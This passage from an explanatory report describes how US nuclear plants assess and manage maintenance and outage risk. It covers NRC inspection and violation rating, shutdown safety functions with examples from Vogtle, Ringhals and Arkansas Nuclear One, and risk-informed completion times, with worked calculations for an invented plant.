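During that week, the control room staff review the assessment at the start of each shift and can change the monitor's inputs if the plant no longer matches the plan. Equipment counts as available if it can perform the function that the PRA assumes. A pump that fails to meet its technical specification, perhaps because some paperwork is incomplete, may still count as available because it can deliver water.

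Equipment under test can also count as available if staff can restore it promptly. For instance, an operator may stand beside a closed valve throughout a test, ready to open it if an accident begins. The action must be simple, be in a written procedure, and require no diagnosis or repair.

Managers from each working group discuss the day's risk at a morning meeting and then brief their staff. Screens around the site show the current risk colour. Before a yellow job starts, a senior reactor operator announces over the loudspeakers which equipment is going out of service, and makes another announcement when the plant returns to green.

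If another pump fails while the feedwater pump is disassembled, the senior reactor operator enters the failure in the monitor and tells plant management if the result is above green. Managers can then move people from other work to the repair that will lower the risk most. Depending on the increase in risk, staff also put up signs and barriers around the equipment that the plant now relies on.

These steps address several of the failures that inspectors found in 1997. The analyst can catch jobs missing from the assessment, and control room staff can reassess the plant after a breakdown. But the models at this site covered fire only qualitatively and left out high winds and external flooding. Moreno and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which supplies reactors and services. They describe how the process is meant to work but do not report how often the reviews catch or miss mistakes.

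### How the NRC inspects

NRC inspectors check maintenance risk under procedure 71111.13. The version in force since September 2026 calls for at least 10 samples a year at a site with one reactor, 12 with two and 14 with three. Inspectors have a budget of 75 to 125 hours a year for a two-reactor site. Each reactor has a new schedule every week, so such a site has about a hundred a year. Inspectors therefore examine only a small part of the work and concentrate on the riskier configurations.

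For each sample, inspectors check that staff accurately assessed the risk before changing the configuration and kept the necessary precautions in place for as long as they were needed. Staff need to know a monitor's limits to use it correctly. For example, a model that omits flooding is not enough on its own when the job could cause a flood.

Inspectors also walk through the plant, because maintenance can create risks that nobody has entered into the software. Technicians may open a fire barrier to run a cable through it, block a sprinkler with scaffolding or connect a temporary hose that could flood a room.

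When equipment breaks down, staff should promptly assess the new configuration unless doing so would delay them in making the plant safe. If they restore the equipment before finishing the assessment, they do not need to complete it.

These inspections cover individual jobs rather than the operator's whole programme. The NRC has a supplemental procedure, 62709, for the programme. Inspectors using it may find that the assessment tool is flawed, or that the operator used a poor method to decide which equipment to leave out.

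### How the NRC rates a violation

If a plant underestimates the risk of a job, its equipment is usually no more likely to fail as a result. The danger is that staff will not take precautions, or will let a risky configuration last longer than necessary. NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020) sets out the reasoning behind the agency's rating method, known as Appendix K. The method measures the part of the risk that the plant failed to recognise:

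risk deficit = (actual rise in CDF − rise calculated by the plant) × hours / 8,760

There are 8,760 hours in a year. If the plant made no assessment, its calculated rise is zero and the deficit equals the whole ICDP. The NRC then assigns a colour:

| Risk deficit | Rating |
|---|---|
| below 10⁻⁶ | Green |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | White |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Yellow |
| above 10⁻⁴ | Red |

The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. These colours rate the operator's mistake and differ from the colours a plant uses for its own configurations. If technicians at the invented plant took diesel A out for 14 days without an assessment, the deficit would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. The NRC would rate the violation white, although the job would be yellow on the plant's typical scale.

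The NRC illustrates the method with hypothetical cases. In one, staff forget to tell the risk program that a steam-driven cooling system has been out of service for 12 days. The program shows a rise in CDF of 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ per year, but the true rise is 6.36 × 10⁻⁵:

(6.36 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.18 × 10⁻⁵) × 288/8,760 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

The violation is rated white. The NRC itself calculates 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ because it subtracts a plant estimate of 10⁻⁶ that does not correspond to 12 days, but the rating is the same.

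In a more serious case, a plant has a diesel and other equipment out of service. The staff expect the work to take 100 hours and calculate an ICDP of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. They overlook maintenance on a set of batteries and on switchyard breakers, while contractors are using cranes near the switchyard. Missing parts and paperwork problems then delay the job by 18 hours, and the true ICDP is 8.2 × 10⁻⁵.

When the ICDP is at least ten times 10⁻⁶, the NRC also subtracts 10⁻⁶, because it does not normally expect plants to take special precautions below that level:

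8.2 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶ = 7.1 × 10⁻⁵

This violation is yellow. Most of the deficit comes from the work that staff left out and little from the delay, without which the true ICDP would still have been about 7.0 × 10⁻⁵.

Precautions can improve the rating. The NRC groups them by purpose, such as making staff more aware of the risk, shortening the job or limiting the rise in risk. Effective action in one or two groups reduces the risk figure by half an order of magnitude, roughly a factor of three. Action in three or more reduces it by a factor of ten. The plant in this case had taken no precautions, but a tenfold reduction would have brought its 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ down to white.

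The credit also matters when a plant calculates the risk correctly but fails to manage it. In a third hypothetical case, the ICDP is 4.1 × 10⁻⁶. Staff brief the technicians and collect the parts in advance, but they do not take the steps their procedure requires to limit the rise in risk. The two kinds of action they did take reduce the rating from white to green.

These factors are a convention for quick decisions. A thorough briefing and a barely adequate one can receive the same credit. The formula also gives plants a reason to overestimate risk, because doing so produces no deficit.

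Appendix K does not apply directly to plants that assess a configuration only by judgement. In those cases, NRC managers decide how serious the violation is, with help from the agency's own risk model if possible. The same applies to most mistakes involving fire or earthquake protection. A wrong assessment of work that has not started is a shortcoming but not a violation of paragraph (a)(4), and the NRC rates it green.

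### Changes in 2026

The May 2026 revision of procedure 71111.13 added the checks of the PRA and changed the number of samples and the inspection hours. It followed a report to Congress under the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on the deployment of new nuclear technology. Neither this revision nor the one in September changed an operator's duty under paragraph (a)(4), because only a change to the regulation could do that.

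The NRC is also rewriting many of its regulations under an executive order of May 2025. On 1 July 2026, it announced the first of two large proposals that affect operating reactors. The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* lists no change to section 50.65, the Maintenance Rule. However, since 2007 the NRC has used the rule's list of equipment to help define which work counts as building a reactor and therefore needs its permission. The proposal would narrow that definition so that companies could build less important parts of a plant earlier.

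Another provision of the proposal could make the PRA more valuable to operators. Section 50.59 determines when an operator can change its plant without the NRC's prior approval, and the provision would let operators use calculated risk to show that a change has no more than a minimal effect. Apostolakis suggested something similar at the 1999 meeting, saying that a plant with a good PRA should be free to make any change that raised CDF by no more than 10⁻⁶. Such a rule would give the NRC another reason to check that operators keep their models current.

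The comment period ran until 31 August. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026), the final rule was due in December.

The second proposal came out in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists its ten main changes, none of them to section 50.65. They include less routine reporting and a new process for imposing requirements on existing plants. That process could affect any future attempt to strengthen the Maintenance Rule. Petrangelo said in 1999 that existing plants were already so safe that the NRC could hardly justify the cost of a new requirement unless it added little burden.

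NRC's February timetable, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), scheduled this second proposal for May and the final rule for 23 November. The proposal appeared about four months late, so if the remaining steps take as long as planned, the final rule will follow in about March 2027.

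## Planning refuelling outages

During a refuelling outage, staff replace part of the reactor's fuel and do work that is impossible at power. The duty to assess maintenance risk continues throughout the outage, but the usual risk model does not fit because it covers upsets to a running reactor whose safety systems are mostly available. During an outage, technicians may have half of those systems disassembled.

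### Why a shut-down reactor can overheat

A day after shutdown, the fuel still produces about half a per cent of the reactor's full thermal power, or roughly 17 megawatts in a large plant. Residual heat removal pumps take this heat away by circulating the reactor's water through coolers. If the pumps stop while the reactor is full, staff have time to respond. They have much less time during "mid-loop" operation. In this state, operators have lowered the water to the middle of the large pipes that connect the reactor vessel to the steam generators, so that technicians can open the steam generators. Less water is available to absorb the heat, and the steam generators can't serve as a backup. Staff may also have opened the containment building to bring equipment in, which would let radioactivity escape.

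Vogtle Unit 1 in Georgia lost its cooling in this state on 20 March 1990, about four weeks into a refuelling outage. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-25* (1990), one of the two transformers that bring grid power to the safety equipment was already out of service for maintenance, as was one of the two emergency diesel generators. The remaining transformer supplied both trains.

At about 9:20 a.m., a truck in the switchyard backed into a support column and cut off that transformer. The remaining diesel started but stopped after 80 seconds. Operators restarted it about 18 minutes after the first start, but it stopped again after 70 seconds. At 9:56 they started it in an emergency mode that bypasses most of its automatic protection, and it kept running.

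In those 36 minutes the water warmed from 32 to 58 °C (90 to 136 °F). At that rate it would have started to boil at about 10:55. The containment hatches were open when the power failed, and staff did not finish closing the building until 11:03.

Unit 1's non-safety equipment and Unit 2 had grid power the whole time, but the design made it difficult to connect either supply to Unit 1's safety equipment, and staff had no procedure for doing so.

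A similar event had occurred before Vogtle, during an outage at Palisades in Michigan. Staff deliberately interrupted the grid supply without realising what depended on it. This stopped the only available service water pump, which cooled the only available diesel generator. The generator overheated, operators shut it down, and the plant lost all AC power. Fortunately, the fuel was in the storage pool at the time. The NRC observed that the technical specifications alone left operators considerable freedom to remove equipment during shutdown, and that the wish to restart quickly could lead them to work on redundant systems at the same time.

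### The industry guideline

The industry's answer was NUMARC 91-06, a guideline issued by the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, NEI's predecessor. It treats good outage planning, based on an understanding of the plant's weak points, as the best way to prevent events during shutdown. Planning revolves around five key safety functions:

- removing decay heat
- keeping enough water in the reactor (inventory control)
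- supplying electrical power
- preventing the nuclear reaction from restarting (reactivity control)
- being able to close the containment building

NRC inspection guidance uses the same list and treats a shut-down plant as safe as long as staff maintain these five functions. According to EPRI, plants now typically monitor others as well.

Vogtle also led the NRC to study shutdown risk in general. The NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) traced most of the weaknesses it found to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'" In every shutdown PRA that NRC staff reviewed for pressurised water reactors, losing residual heat removal while the water was low was a dominant source of core damage risk. The staff thought that NUMARC 91-06 covered almost everything an outage programme needed, except for instruments and plans for fires. They also considered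 requiring two on-site power sources whenever the water was low. Vogtle had only one, and the standard technical specifications did not require two.

In 1997, NRC staff estimated how much voluntary measures reduced the core damage frequency (CDF) of pressurised water reactors during shutdown. The estimated CDF was about 10⁻² per reactor-year without the measures, 8 × 10⁻⁵ with minimal use of NUMARC 91-06 and a 1988 NRC letter on low water levels, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ with thorough use of both. These figures come from modelled cases, not from records of actual outages. If they are even roughly right, most of the safety of a shut-down reactor came from steps that operators had chosen to take.

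### Counting what is left

Planners first divide the outage into plant operating states, which are periods when the temperature, pressure, water level and openings in the reactor stay roughly the same, so that the same equipment can do the same job. For each state, they then work through a decision tree for each safety function. The branches depend on which means of performing the function are still available, and each path ends in a colour. Unlike the colour bands used at power, these colours are usually based on a count of the available means rather than a calculated risk.

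Suppose that the invented plant has two residual heat removal trains, A and B. Its tree for decay heat removal has two questions:

1. Has the plant flooded the refuelling cavity, the deep pool above the open reactor? If so, it needs at least one means of cooling. If not, it needs two.
2. How many means of cooling are available? Each train counts as one. The steam generators together count as one if they are full and the reactor is closed.

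The result is green if the plant has more than the minimum, yellow if it has exactly the minimum, orange if it has fewer than the minimum but at least one, and red if it has none. The two minimums follow the number of trains the standard specifications required in 1993, and the rest is invented.

The draft schedule has technicians dismantling pump B on day 5, while the water is at mid-loop:

| Step | Minimum | Draft schedule | Revised schedule |
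|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3: reactor closed and full | 2 | A, B and steam generators: green | A, B and steam generators: green |
| Day 5: mid-loop | 2 | A only: orange | A and B: yellow |
| Day 8: cavity flooded | 1 | A and B: green | A only: yellow |

The planners move the work on pump B to day 8. The plant now has two yellow steps instead of one orange and one green, and it never has less than the minimum.

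The two yellow steps are far from equal, however. A simple calculation shows how long staff would have if all cooling stopped:

time to boil = mass of water × 4.2 kJ/kg°C × temperature rise ÷ decay heat

Assume that the water starts at 40 °C and has to warm by 60 °C. At mid-loop the plant has 100 tonnes of water and 12 megawatts of decay heat. With the cavity flooded it has 1,500 tonnes and 10 megawatts:

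- mid-loop: 100,000 × 4.2 × 60 ÷ 12,000 = 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes
- cavity flooded: 1,500,000 × 4.2 × 60 ÷ 10,000 = 37,800 seconds, or 10.5 hours

Planners can also use time to boil to judge the benefit of waiting. If they postponed the mid-loop period until decay heat had fallen to 6 megawatts, staff would have 70 minutes instead of 35. Some plants therefore include time to boil in the tree, so that a shorter time requires more backup.

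Another weakness is that each tree covers a single function. If work on diesel A turns electrical power yellow in the same week that work on pump B turns decay heat removal yellow, the trees do not show how much worse the combination is. Morgan (2015), working for EPRI, reported gaps in the industry's guidance on judging overall risk when several functions are involved. A shutdown PRA can assess the functions together, but plants do not need one for every purpose. NRC (2000) noted that its guidance on risk-based decisions in many cases accepted a qualitative treatment of operating modes missing from a PRA.

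### ORAM

EPRI began its Outage Risk Assessment and Management (ORAM) projects in 1992 and developed software to work through the trees. In 1995 it created a companion program, Sentinel, for maintenance at power, and two years later it merged the two into ORAM-Sentinel. According to the *ORAM-Sentinel Version 3.4 User's Manual* (Boyd, Choi and colleagues, 2001), more than 65 reactors used the program or its predecessors.

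The program imports the outage schedule, identifies the equipment that the jobs take out of service and assigns a colour to each safety function in each configuration. It also recommends precautions and lets planners compare a proposed change with the original schedule. One module assesses high-risk jobs across several safety functions, which partly addresses the problem of separate trees. Another uses PRA methods to estimate the probability of boiling or core damage during the outage.

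The two-reactor American site that runs EOOS at power uses ORAM for outages. As Moreno and colleagues describe, a risk analyst first runs the previous outage's schedule through the model and checks that the results match the records. Core design specialists calculate the time to boil for the coming outage, and the analyst enters the decay heat curve. The analyst then assesses the schedule at least four times, at four, three, two and one months before the outage. At a review meeting after each assessment, the analyst explains what caused any raised colour and suggests changing the schedule or adding precautions.

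Once the outage starts, staff review the results every day for the past 24 hours and the next 24. If the schedule changes significantly, they run the model again. Where a function has too little backup, managers can approve a contingency plan. The analyst adds the plan to the model, so a colour can improve because of a plan as well as because of equipment.

### A calculated risk at Ringhals

Ringhals 3 and 4 in Sweden do almost all their maintenance during shutdown because of their technical specifications. In 2018 the plant acquired RiskWatcher models for both reactors to improve its outage planning. *Risk Assessment of Outage Plans at Ringhals NPP Using RiskWatcher* (Bjereld, 2019) explains how analysts adapted the plant's PRA and what they learned from an outage of Ringhals 4.

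The models calculate CDF for ten operating states, from full power to "static shutdown", in which the steam generators cannot cool the reactor. Users can mark more than 1,000 components as out of service. The models leave out mid-loop operation, which these reactors generally avoid. They also leave out refuelling, because the analysts had identified no event in that state that would cause core damage within the 24 hours the PRA covers. Models of the spent fuel pools were still under development.

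The main adjustment concerned time. An ordinary PRA gives the yearly contribution of each state, and that contribution is small if the state is short. A risk monitor needs the rate while the plant is actually in the state:

rate in the state = yearly frequency × 8,760 ÷ hours per year in the state

Ringhals spends about 0.7 per cent of the year, or 61 hours, in cold shutdown. An event with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per calendar year in that state therefore has a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year while the state lasts. This adjustment also reveals a flaw in the original PRA's list of events, because analysts may have left a rare event out of the shutdown model on the grounds that the state is so short, although the event is as likely in any given hour of shutdown as it is at power.

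The formula works for events that can happen at any time, such as a grid failure, but not for those that a particular job causes. A crane can drop a load only during a lift. The analysts therefore added switches for lifting the reactor head and moving heavy equipment in the turbine hall, so the model includes the risk of a drop only when the schedule contains a lift. They had not yet done this for excess pressure in the reactor, which can result from actions that operators take once per outage. The model therefore wrongly doubles the risk from those actions if a state lasts twice as long as usual.

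Analysts assessed the outage plan 120 days and 30 days before the outage. Each time they calculated three curves: the risk of the operating states alone, the risk with every item listed in the work orders out of service, and the risk with a corrected list agreed with the planners. The second curve greatly overstated the risk because work orders list all the equipment a job affects, even a valve that technicians only want to check for flow. Correcting the list took time but was necessary.

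The calculated risk was highest at low power and during the descent to hot standby, when some of the actions needed to shut the reactor down add risk, and again in static shutdown. The draft schedule showed tests on redundant residual heat removal trains happening at the same time, but staff planned to do them one after the other, so they were rated green. Tests on the safety injection system would be yellow if all the valves were unavailable together. A project on the compressed air system would disable equipment for the whole outage, but the model overstated its risk because it did not account for air from Ringhals 3 or the extra diesels brought in.

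Ringhals sets its yellow limit at 10 times the risk of normal power operation and its red limit at 100 times. It uses the same limits for every state, even though the assumptions behind the results are less certain in some states than in others. Bjereld concluded that even a fairly direct conversion of the PRA gave useful insights, but that comparing states, for example to choose the best time for a repair, might need a more detailed model.

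Japanese engineers have also combined the two kinds of monitoring. *Risk Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Applications Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Kuramoto, 2014) describes a system called COSMOS, used mainly to monitor risk during maintenance at power and to evaluate shutdown risk for every outage.

### Jobs that interfere with each other

Trees and models account for equipment being unavailable only if someone has marked it so. If a job disables a cooling train and nobody notices, the colour does not change.

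To find out how often outage work goes wrong, St. Germain, Hugo and colleagues (2017), in *Technologies for Detecting Interactions between Current Plant Configuration States and Component Manipulations*, reviewed the event reports that American operators filed from 2010 to 2015 for shut-down reactors. They judged that 248 of the events were related to the way staff carried out the outage, and that 113 of these were reasonably preventable. Some had more than one cause:

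| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Poor procedures or failure to follow them | 66 |
| Loss of control over the plant's configuration | 26 |
| Mistakes in changing operating mode | 13 |
| Poor work practices | 11 |
| Checking or operating components wrongly | 6 |
| Problems with clearance orders | 5 |

A clearance order isolates equipment so that people can work on it safely. Staff may have to close valves and open breakers far from the job to protect workers from hot water or electric shock. St. Germain and colleagues found numerous cases in which a clearance order isolated part of a system that the plant then needed to remove decay heat. Other orders stayed in force too long and disabled equipment needed for restart.

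Late changes to work instructions cause similar trouble. Planners schedule each job for a period when the plant can do without the equipment it affects. A revision may change which equipment that is, but staff do not always check whether the revised job still fits its place in the schedule. Tests can also start safety systems unexpectedly if the plant is not in the condition the test was written for.

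The list also includes simple slips. At Salem 2 in 2012, someone selected the wrong component during refuelling and isolated the cooling water to a diesel generator. At Monticello in 2015, a wrongly connected jumper wire stopped shutdown cooling. A schedule review could not have predicted either mistake, but it could ensure that the plant had enough backup when one occurred. None of the outage events led to a serious accident.

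In *A Tool to Support Improved Outage Risk Management*, St. Germain and Hugo note that existing risk monitors do not typically show the plant's actual configuration in real time during an outage. They propose software that would search procedures and work orders for combinations such as "close" and a valve number, compare them with what the plant needs now and in the next stage of the outage, and display a warning to staff if they conflict. The tool was a prototype, and they expected people to remain the main means of control.

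### The dropped stator at Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, contractors at Arkansas Nuclear One were removing the stator, the 525-ton stationary part of the main generator, from Unit 1. Their temporary crane collapsed, killing one worker and injuring eight. The stator struck the turbine deck and fell more than 30 feet into the bay below.

Unit 1 was in a refuelling outage with fuel in the vessel and more than 23 feet of water above the vessel's flange. The impact cut off its grid supply for six days. Both diesels started, and operators restored one train of decay heat removal within 6 minutes and the other within 16. The large volume of water kept the temperature almost constant. Unit 2, which was at full power, shut down automatically. Water from a broken fire main then caused a short circuit that disconnected Unit 2 from one of its grid supplies.

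According to NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2013), the operator's risk assessment team asked during the outage review in January whether "flying the stator on the turbine deck" needed a contingency plan. Outage managers decided that it did not, because they thought an accident was very unlikely and the water level would be high. They arranged only a backup power supply for a pump that helps cool the spent fuel pool, and staff had not installed it when the stator lift began.

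But the plant's only operable grid supply ran beneath the path of the load. The operator's checklist for heavy lifts suggested several responses to this situation, including assessing the safety functions as if the load would fall. If staff had done this, they would have counted no grid supplies, although the outage plan required at least one.

The accident could have happened at a worse time. The replacement stator was scheduled to arrive while one train of electrical equipment, including one of the two diesels, was out of service. An accident then would have left Unit 1 dependent on the other diesel. NRC inspectors found no firm rules linking the stator work to the rest of the outage.

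Staff had judged the lift unlikely to affect Unit 2 because no equipment was directly under the load's path. The inspectors accepted that the staff had followed the guidelines for a reactor at power. However, the broken fire main shows that damage can spread well beyond that path.

In its follow-up inspection report, *Arkansas Nuclear One* (2014), the NRC concluded that the missing contingency plan broke no rule. The operator's procedure classed the lift as high impact but low probability and required no plan for that category, which the inspectors found consistent with the industry guideline. The violation was that the operator had not adequately reviewed the crane's design or ensured that it was tested with a load of at least 125 per cent of the expected weight.

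NRC analysts estimated that, given what had happened, the probability of core damage at Unit 1 was 3.8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 2,600. Almost all of that risk came from the chance that both diesels would fail and not be restored. The estimate made the violation provisionally red. The operator objected that the calculation gave no credit for its emergency mitigation equipment, and the agency acknowledged that some credit might be appropriate. NRC's *Arkansas Nuclear One, Units 1 and 2* (2014) lists final ratings of yellow for both reactors.

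The decision not to have a plan was based on the judgement that a drop was improbable. The operator's investigation later found that one of the crane's towers could not support the load, and that the contractors had wrongly stated that the crane had lifted heavier components at other power stations. A load test would have checked the judgement directly, and a safety function assessment that assumed a drop would have made it unnecessary.

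## Repair deadlines calculated from risk

The Maintenance Rule requires plants to assess the risk of a job, but it does not change the completion times in the technical specifications. If a diesel generator has a 14-day limit and a spare part will not arrive until day 15, the plant has to shut down, even if the risk monitor shows that the risk is low. Since 2007 the NRC has let approved plants calculate a longer limit, called a risk-informed completion time. This use of a risk monitor has more legal force than any other in the United States, because the calculated limit determines how long a reactor can keep running with equipment out of service.

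### From fixed times to calculated ones

The fixed completion times come mostly from experience and engineering judgement. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the NRC approved risk-based changes to the technical specifications of a few plants, including Millstone, Palo Verde and the South Texas Project. After a meeting in 1998, the NRC suggested that the industry look at the specifications as a whole. Initiative 4b, one of the eight that followed, proposed a completion time that depends on what else is out of service.

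EPRI's *Risk-Managed Technical Specifications (RMTS) Guidelines* (2004) describes the structure that plants still use. The existing fixed time becomes a "front stop". Staff can go beyond it if the calculated time is longer, but never beyond a "backstop" of 30 days. EPRI chose 30 days because some fixed times were already that long and complicated repairs can take a month. It expected plants to rarely need more than about two weeks.

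NEI issued its own guideline, NEI 06-09, in November 2006, and the NRC accepted it with conditions in May 2007. A plant also needs a licence amendment, so the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, wrote a template for one, TSTF-505. The NRC made the template available in 2012 but suspended its approval in November 2016, after staff reviewing applications from individual plants found that it did not reflect the conditions attached to the guideline. The task force submitted a revised version in July 2018.

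### What the licence allows

The standard wording appears in NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, which accompanies the 2018 template. In its example, staff have either 7 days or a calculated time to restore a subsystem. If they miss the deadline, operators must shut the reactor down within 6 hours and bring it to a cold condition within 36 hours.

A plant can use a calculated time only when the reactor is at power or starting up, unless its PRA also supports other modes. The affected system must still be able to do its job if nothing else fails. One diesel out of two therefore qualifies, but two out of two do not. The other limits are numerical:

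| | Core damage | Large early release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management actions required | ICDP of 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Equipment must be back in service | ICDP of 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| No voluntary entry above | CDF of 10⁻³ per year | LERF of 10⁻⁴ per year |
| Longest time allowed | 30 days | 30 days |

Most of these numbers match the industry's maintenance guideline. The guideline advises plants not to pass an ICDP of 10⁻⁵ during ordinary maintenance, but a plant relying on a calculated completion time must shut down if it passes that value.

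Whichever limit is reached first sets the deadline. The release limits are one-tenth of the core damage limits, so they set the deadline whenever more than a tenth of the added core damage accidents would cause a large early release.

The plant must also periodically check the combined risk from its extensions. Together, they must raise the CDF by less than 10⁻⁵ per year and the LERF by less than 10⁻⁶ per year. The plant's total CDF must stay below 10⁻⁴ per year and its total LERF below 10⁻⁵ per year.

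### The invented plant's deadlines

Suppose that the invented plant has a fixed completion time of 14 days for a diesel. With diesel A in planned maintenance, the CDF is 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ per year above the baseline. The time to reach the limit is:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (8.7 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.115 years, or about 42 days

The backstop therefore governs, and the plant has 30 days. The same calculation gives very different results for other configurations:

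| Configuration | Actions required after | ICDP limit reached after | Longest calculated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in planned maintenance | 4.2 days | 42 days | 30 days |
| A found failed, shared cause possible | 2 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Other equipment out, CDF of 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 hours | 7.6 days | 7.6 days |
| Both diesels out | 3 hours | 29 hours | None |

As the last row shows, the plant could run for more than a day with no diesels if ICDP were the only criterion. The programme therefore also needs a rule that does not depend on the calculation.

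If the equipment in the third row had a fixed time of 7 days, the programme would add only about 14 hours. If the fixed time were 14 days, the programme would add nothing, but staff could still use the full 14 days because the template offers the calculated time as an alternative to the fixed one. The programme therefore loosens the specifications where the model shows low risk but does not tighten them where it shows high risk. The Maintenance Rule still requires staff to manage the risk in those high-risk cases.

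Precautions usually begin before a plant needs the extension. In comments on a draft of the guideline, NRC staff noted that the action threshold is a tenth of the limit, so a configuration with a calculated time of 30 days reaches it after three. Three days was also a typical fixed time. At the invented plant, staff would have been taking precautions for almost ten days by the time the 14-day limit expired.

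The yearly limit restricts how often the plant can keep equipment out past the fixed time, and only the risk added after that time counts towards it. Keeping diesel A out from day 14 to day 30 adds 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant could do this twice in a year but not three times.

### When something else breaks

A calculated deadline is valid only for the plant configuration it was based on. Staff must calculate the new deadline before a planned change. After a breakdown, they must calculate it within 12 hours, or within the fixed completion time if that is shorter. They can skip the recalculation if the change lowers the risk and would only lengthen the deadline.

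Suppose that diesel A has been out for 20 days when other equipment fails and the CDF rises to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The plant has already accumulated an ICDP of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves 5.2 × 10⁻⁶:

5.2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (4.8 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.011 years, or about 4 days

The deadline for diesel A moves from day 30 to day 24. If technicians repair the other equipment in two days, risk accumulates slowly again and the calculated limit moves to about day 33, so the deadline returns to the 30-day backstop.

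If diesel B fails on day 20 instead, the plant loses all diesel power and can no longer use the programme. Diesel A's fixed repair time ran out six days earlier, so the 6-hour limit for shutting down starts immediately. The remaining ICDP would have allowed about 15 hours.

The template also covers common-cause failures. After a breakdown, staff investigate whether similar equipment has the same fault. If they have not finished by the end of the fixed completion time, they can include the higher probability of a shared failure in the calculation, which gives the invented plant 20 days. Alternatively, they can leave the calculation unchanged and take extra precautions, such as protecting diesel B and, if practicable, stopping work that could disturb the grid supply. The plant then keeps the full 30 days, even though staff do not yet know whether diesel B has the fault.

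### The PRA a plant needs

A plant can assess ordinary maintenance with a PRA that leaves out fire, as long as staff consider fire in some other way. If the plant calculates completion times from risk, its PRA must quantify the risk from fires and floods inside the plant and from any other hazard that matters. Moreno and colleagues described the planning process at a two-reactor site whose models covered fire only qualitatively. That site would have had to extend its models before it could calculate completion times.

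For earthquakes and some other external hazards, a plant without a detailed model can use a bounding estimate of the risk, which is deliberately high. The high estimate shortens the repair deadline.

The internal events and fire models must pass peer review, normally at the middle of three levels in the industry standard. When the plant applies, the NRC examines the review results, the main assumptions and the procedure for updating the model. Afterwards the plant can change its data and model, but needs prior approval to use a method that the NRC has not accepted. Each time analysts update the monitor's version of the model, they must test that it still matches the PRA and that each component still maps to the right basic events. Staff who decide whether equipment is operable or who calculate completion times need training in the programme.

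Staff can also take credit for equipment that is only partly broken. A diesel that starts too slowly to meet its specification is legally inoperable, but it might still prevent core damage in most accidents. If the PRA supports this, the calculated risk is lower and the completion time is longer. The credit applies only to the inoperable equipment.

### Asking the NRC for more time

A plant without a programme can ask the NRC for enforcement discretion when it is about to miss a repair deadline. If the agency agrees, it does not enforce the deadline for a stated period, and the plant can stay at power while staff finish the repair. Weglian describes this as a one-time request that relies on a detailed risk assessment of every configuration planned for the period.

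Enforcement discretion and calculated completion times use the same kind of calculation. With enforcement discretion, NRC staff look at one repair and can refuse the request. With a calculated completion time, they have already approved the method and the limits, and the operator applies them without asking. The operator has more certainty and doesn't have to put together a case under time pressure, but the NRC can no longer question the assumptions behind a particular extension before it begins.

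Enforcement discretion can still be useful to a plant with a programme for calculating repair deadlines, because the calculated time cannot exceed 30 days or cover a complete loss of function. A plant that wants to go beyond either limit has to ask the regulator for discretion.

In either case, the alternative is to shut down, which has its own risks. At Ringhals, for example, the calculated risk was highest at low power and on the way to hot standby. One reason EPRI gave for flexible completion times was to avoid unnecessary changes of operating mode.

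### Adoption

The South Texas Project was the first plant to get approval, in 2007. One of its representatives was on the panel when ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee, discussed the initiative. Vogtle Units 1 and 2 were next, but did not get approval until 2017, while the original template was suspended.

Adoption then sped up. According to NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, operators had applied to calculate their own completion times at 71 reactors by the end of September 2025. The agency had approved 65 and was reviewing the other six. The approvals cover roughly two-thirds of the approximately 94 reactors operating in the United States. An earlier report in the series listed 62 approvals out of the same 71 applications.

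More plants are still applying. Vistra OpCo's *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications*, from 2026, seeks a programme for Davis-Besse in Ohio.

The NRC's totals count permissions, not how often plants have gone past a fixed deadline or by how many days, so they cannot confirm EPRI's expectation that long extensions would be rare.

The NRC also accepts this approval as evidence of an adequate PRA when a plant requests a faster review of an issue with very low safety significance. Diablo Canyon in California used this process in July 2025 to request a change to the specifications for its emergency diesels.

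### Permanent changes to the plant

The NRC's July 2026 proposal would apply a similar idea to permanent changes. Under section 50.59, an operator that wants to modify its plant checks the change against a list of criteria and needs a licence amendment if the change meets any of them. The first two criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. Engineers now assess these increases mainly with qualitative arguments and judgement. When the NRC wrote the current criteria in 1999, it did not allow engineers to use PRA results, although it expected that this might become possible.

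A new paragraph, 50.59(e), would let operators use the change in CDF and LERF to answer these two questions. The other criteria would not change, and operators could keep using the present approach. The NRC would require a PRA that fully covers the proposed change and that it has already accepted for another use. A plant with calculated completion times might therefore already have a suitable model. The change would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, the principle that a plant should not rely on any single barrier or system.

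A calculated completion time lasts 30 days at most, but a modification may stay in place for decades. If a change raised the CDF by 10⁻⁶ per year, the increase suggested at the 1999 advisory committee meeting, it would add 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage over 20 years, which is twice the limit for a single repair.

At present, an operator usually needs NRC approval to replace a computer method in a plant's safety analysis, even with a more accurate one. Under a companion provision of the proposal, the NRC could instead approve the operator's process for testing methods and estimating their errors. The operator could then change a method covered by that process without further review.

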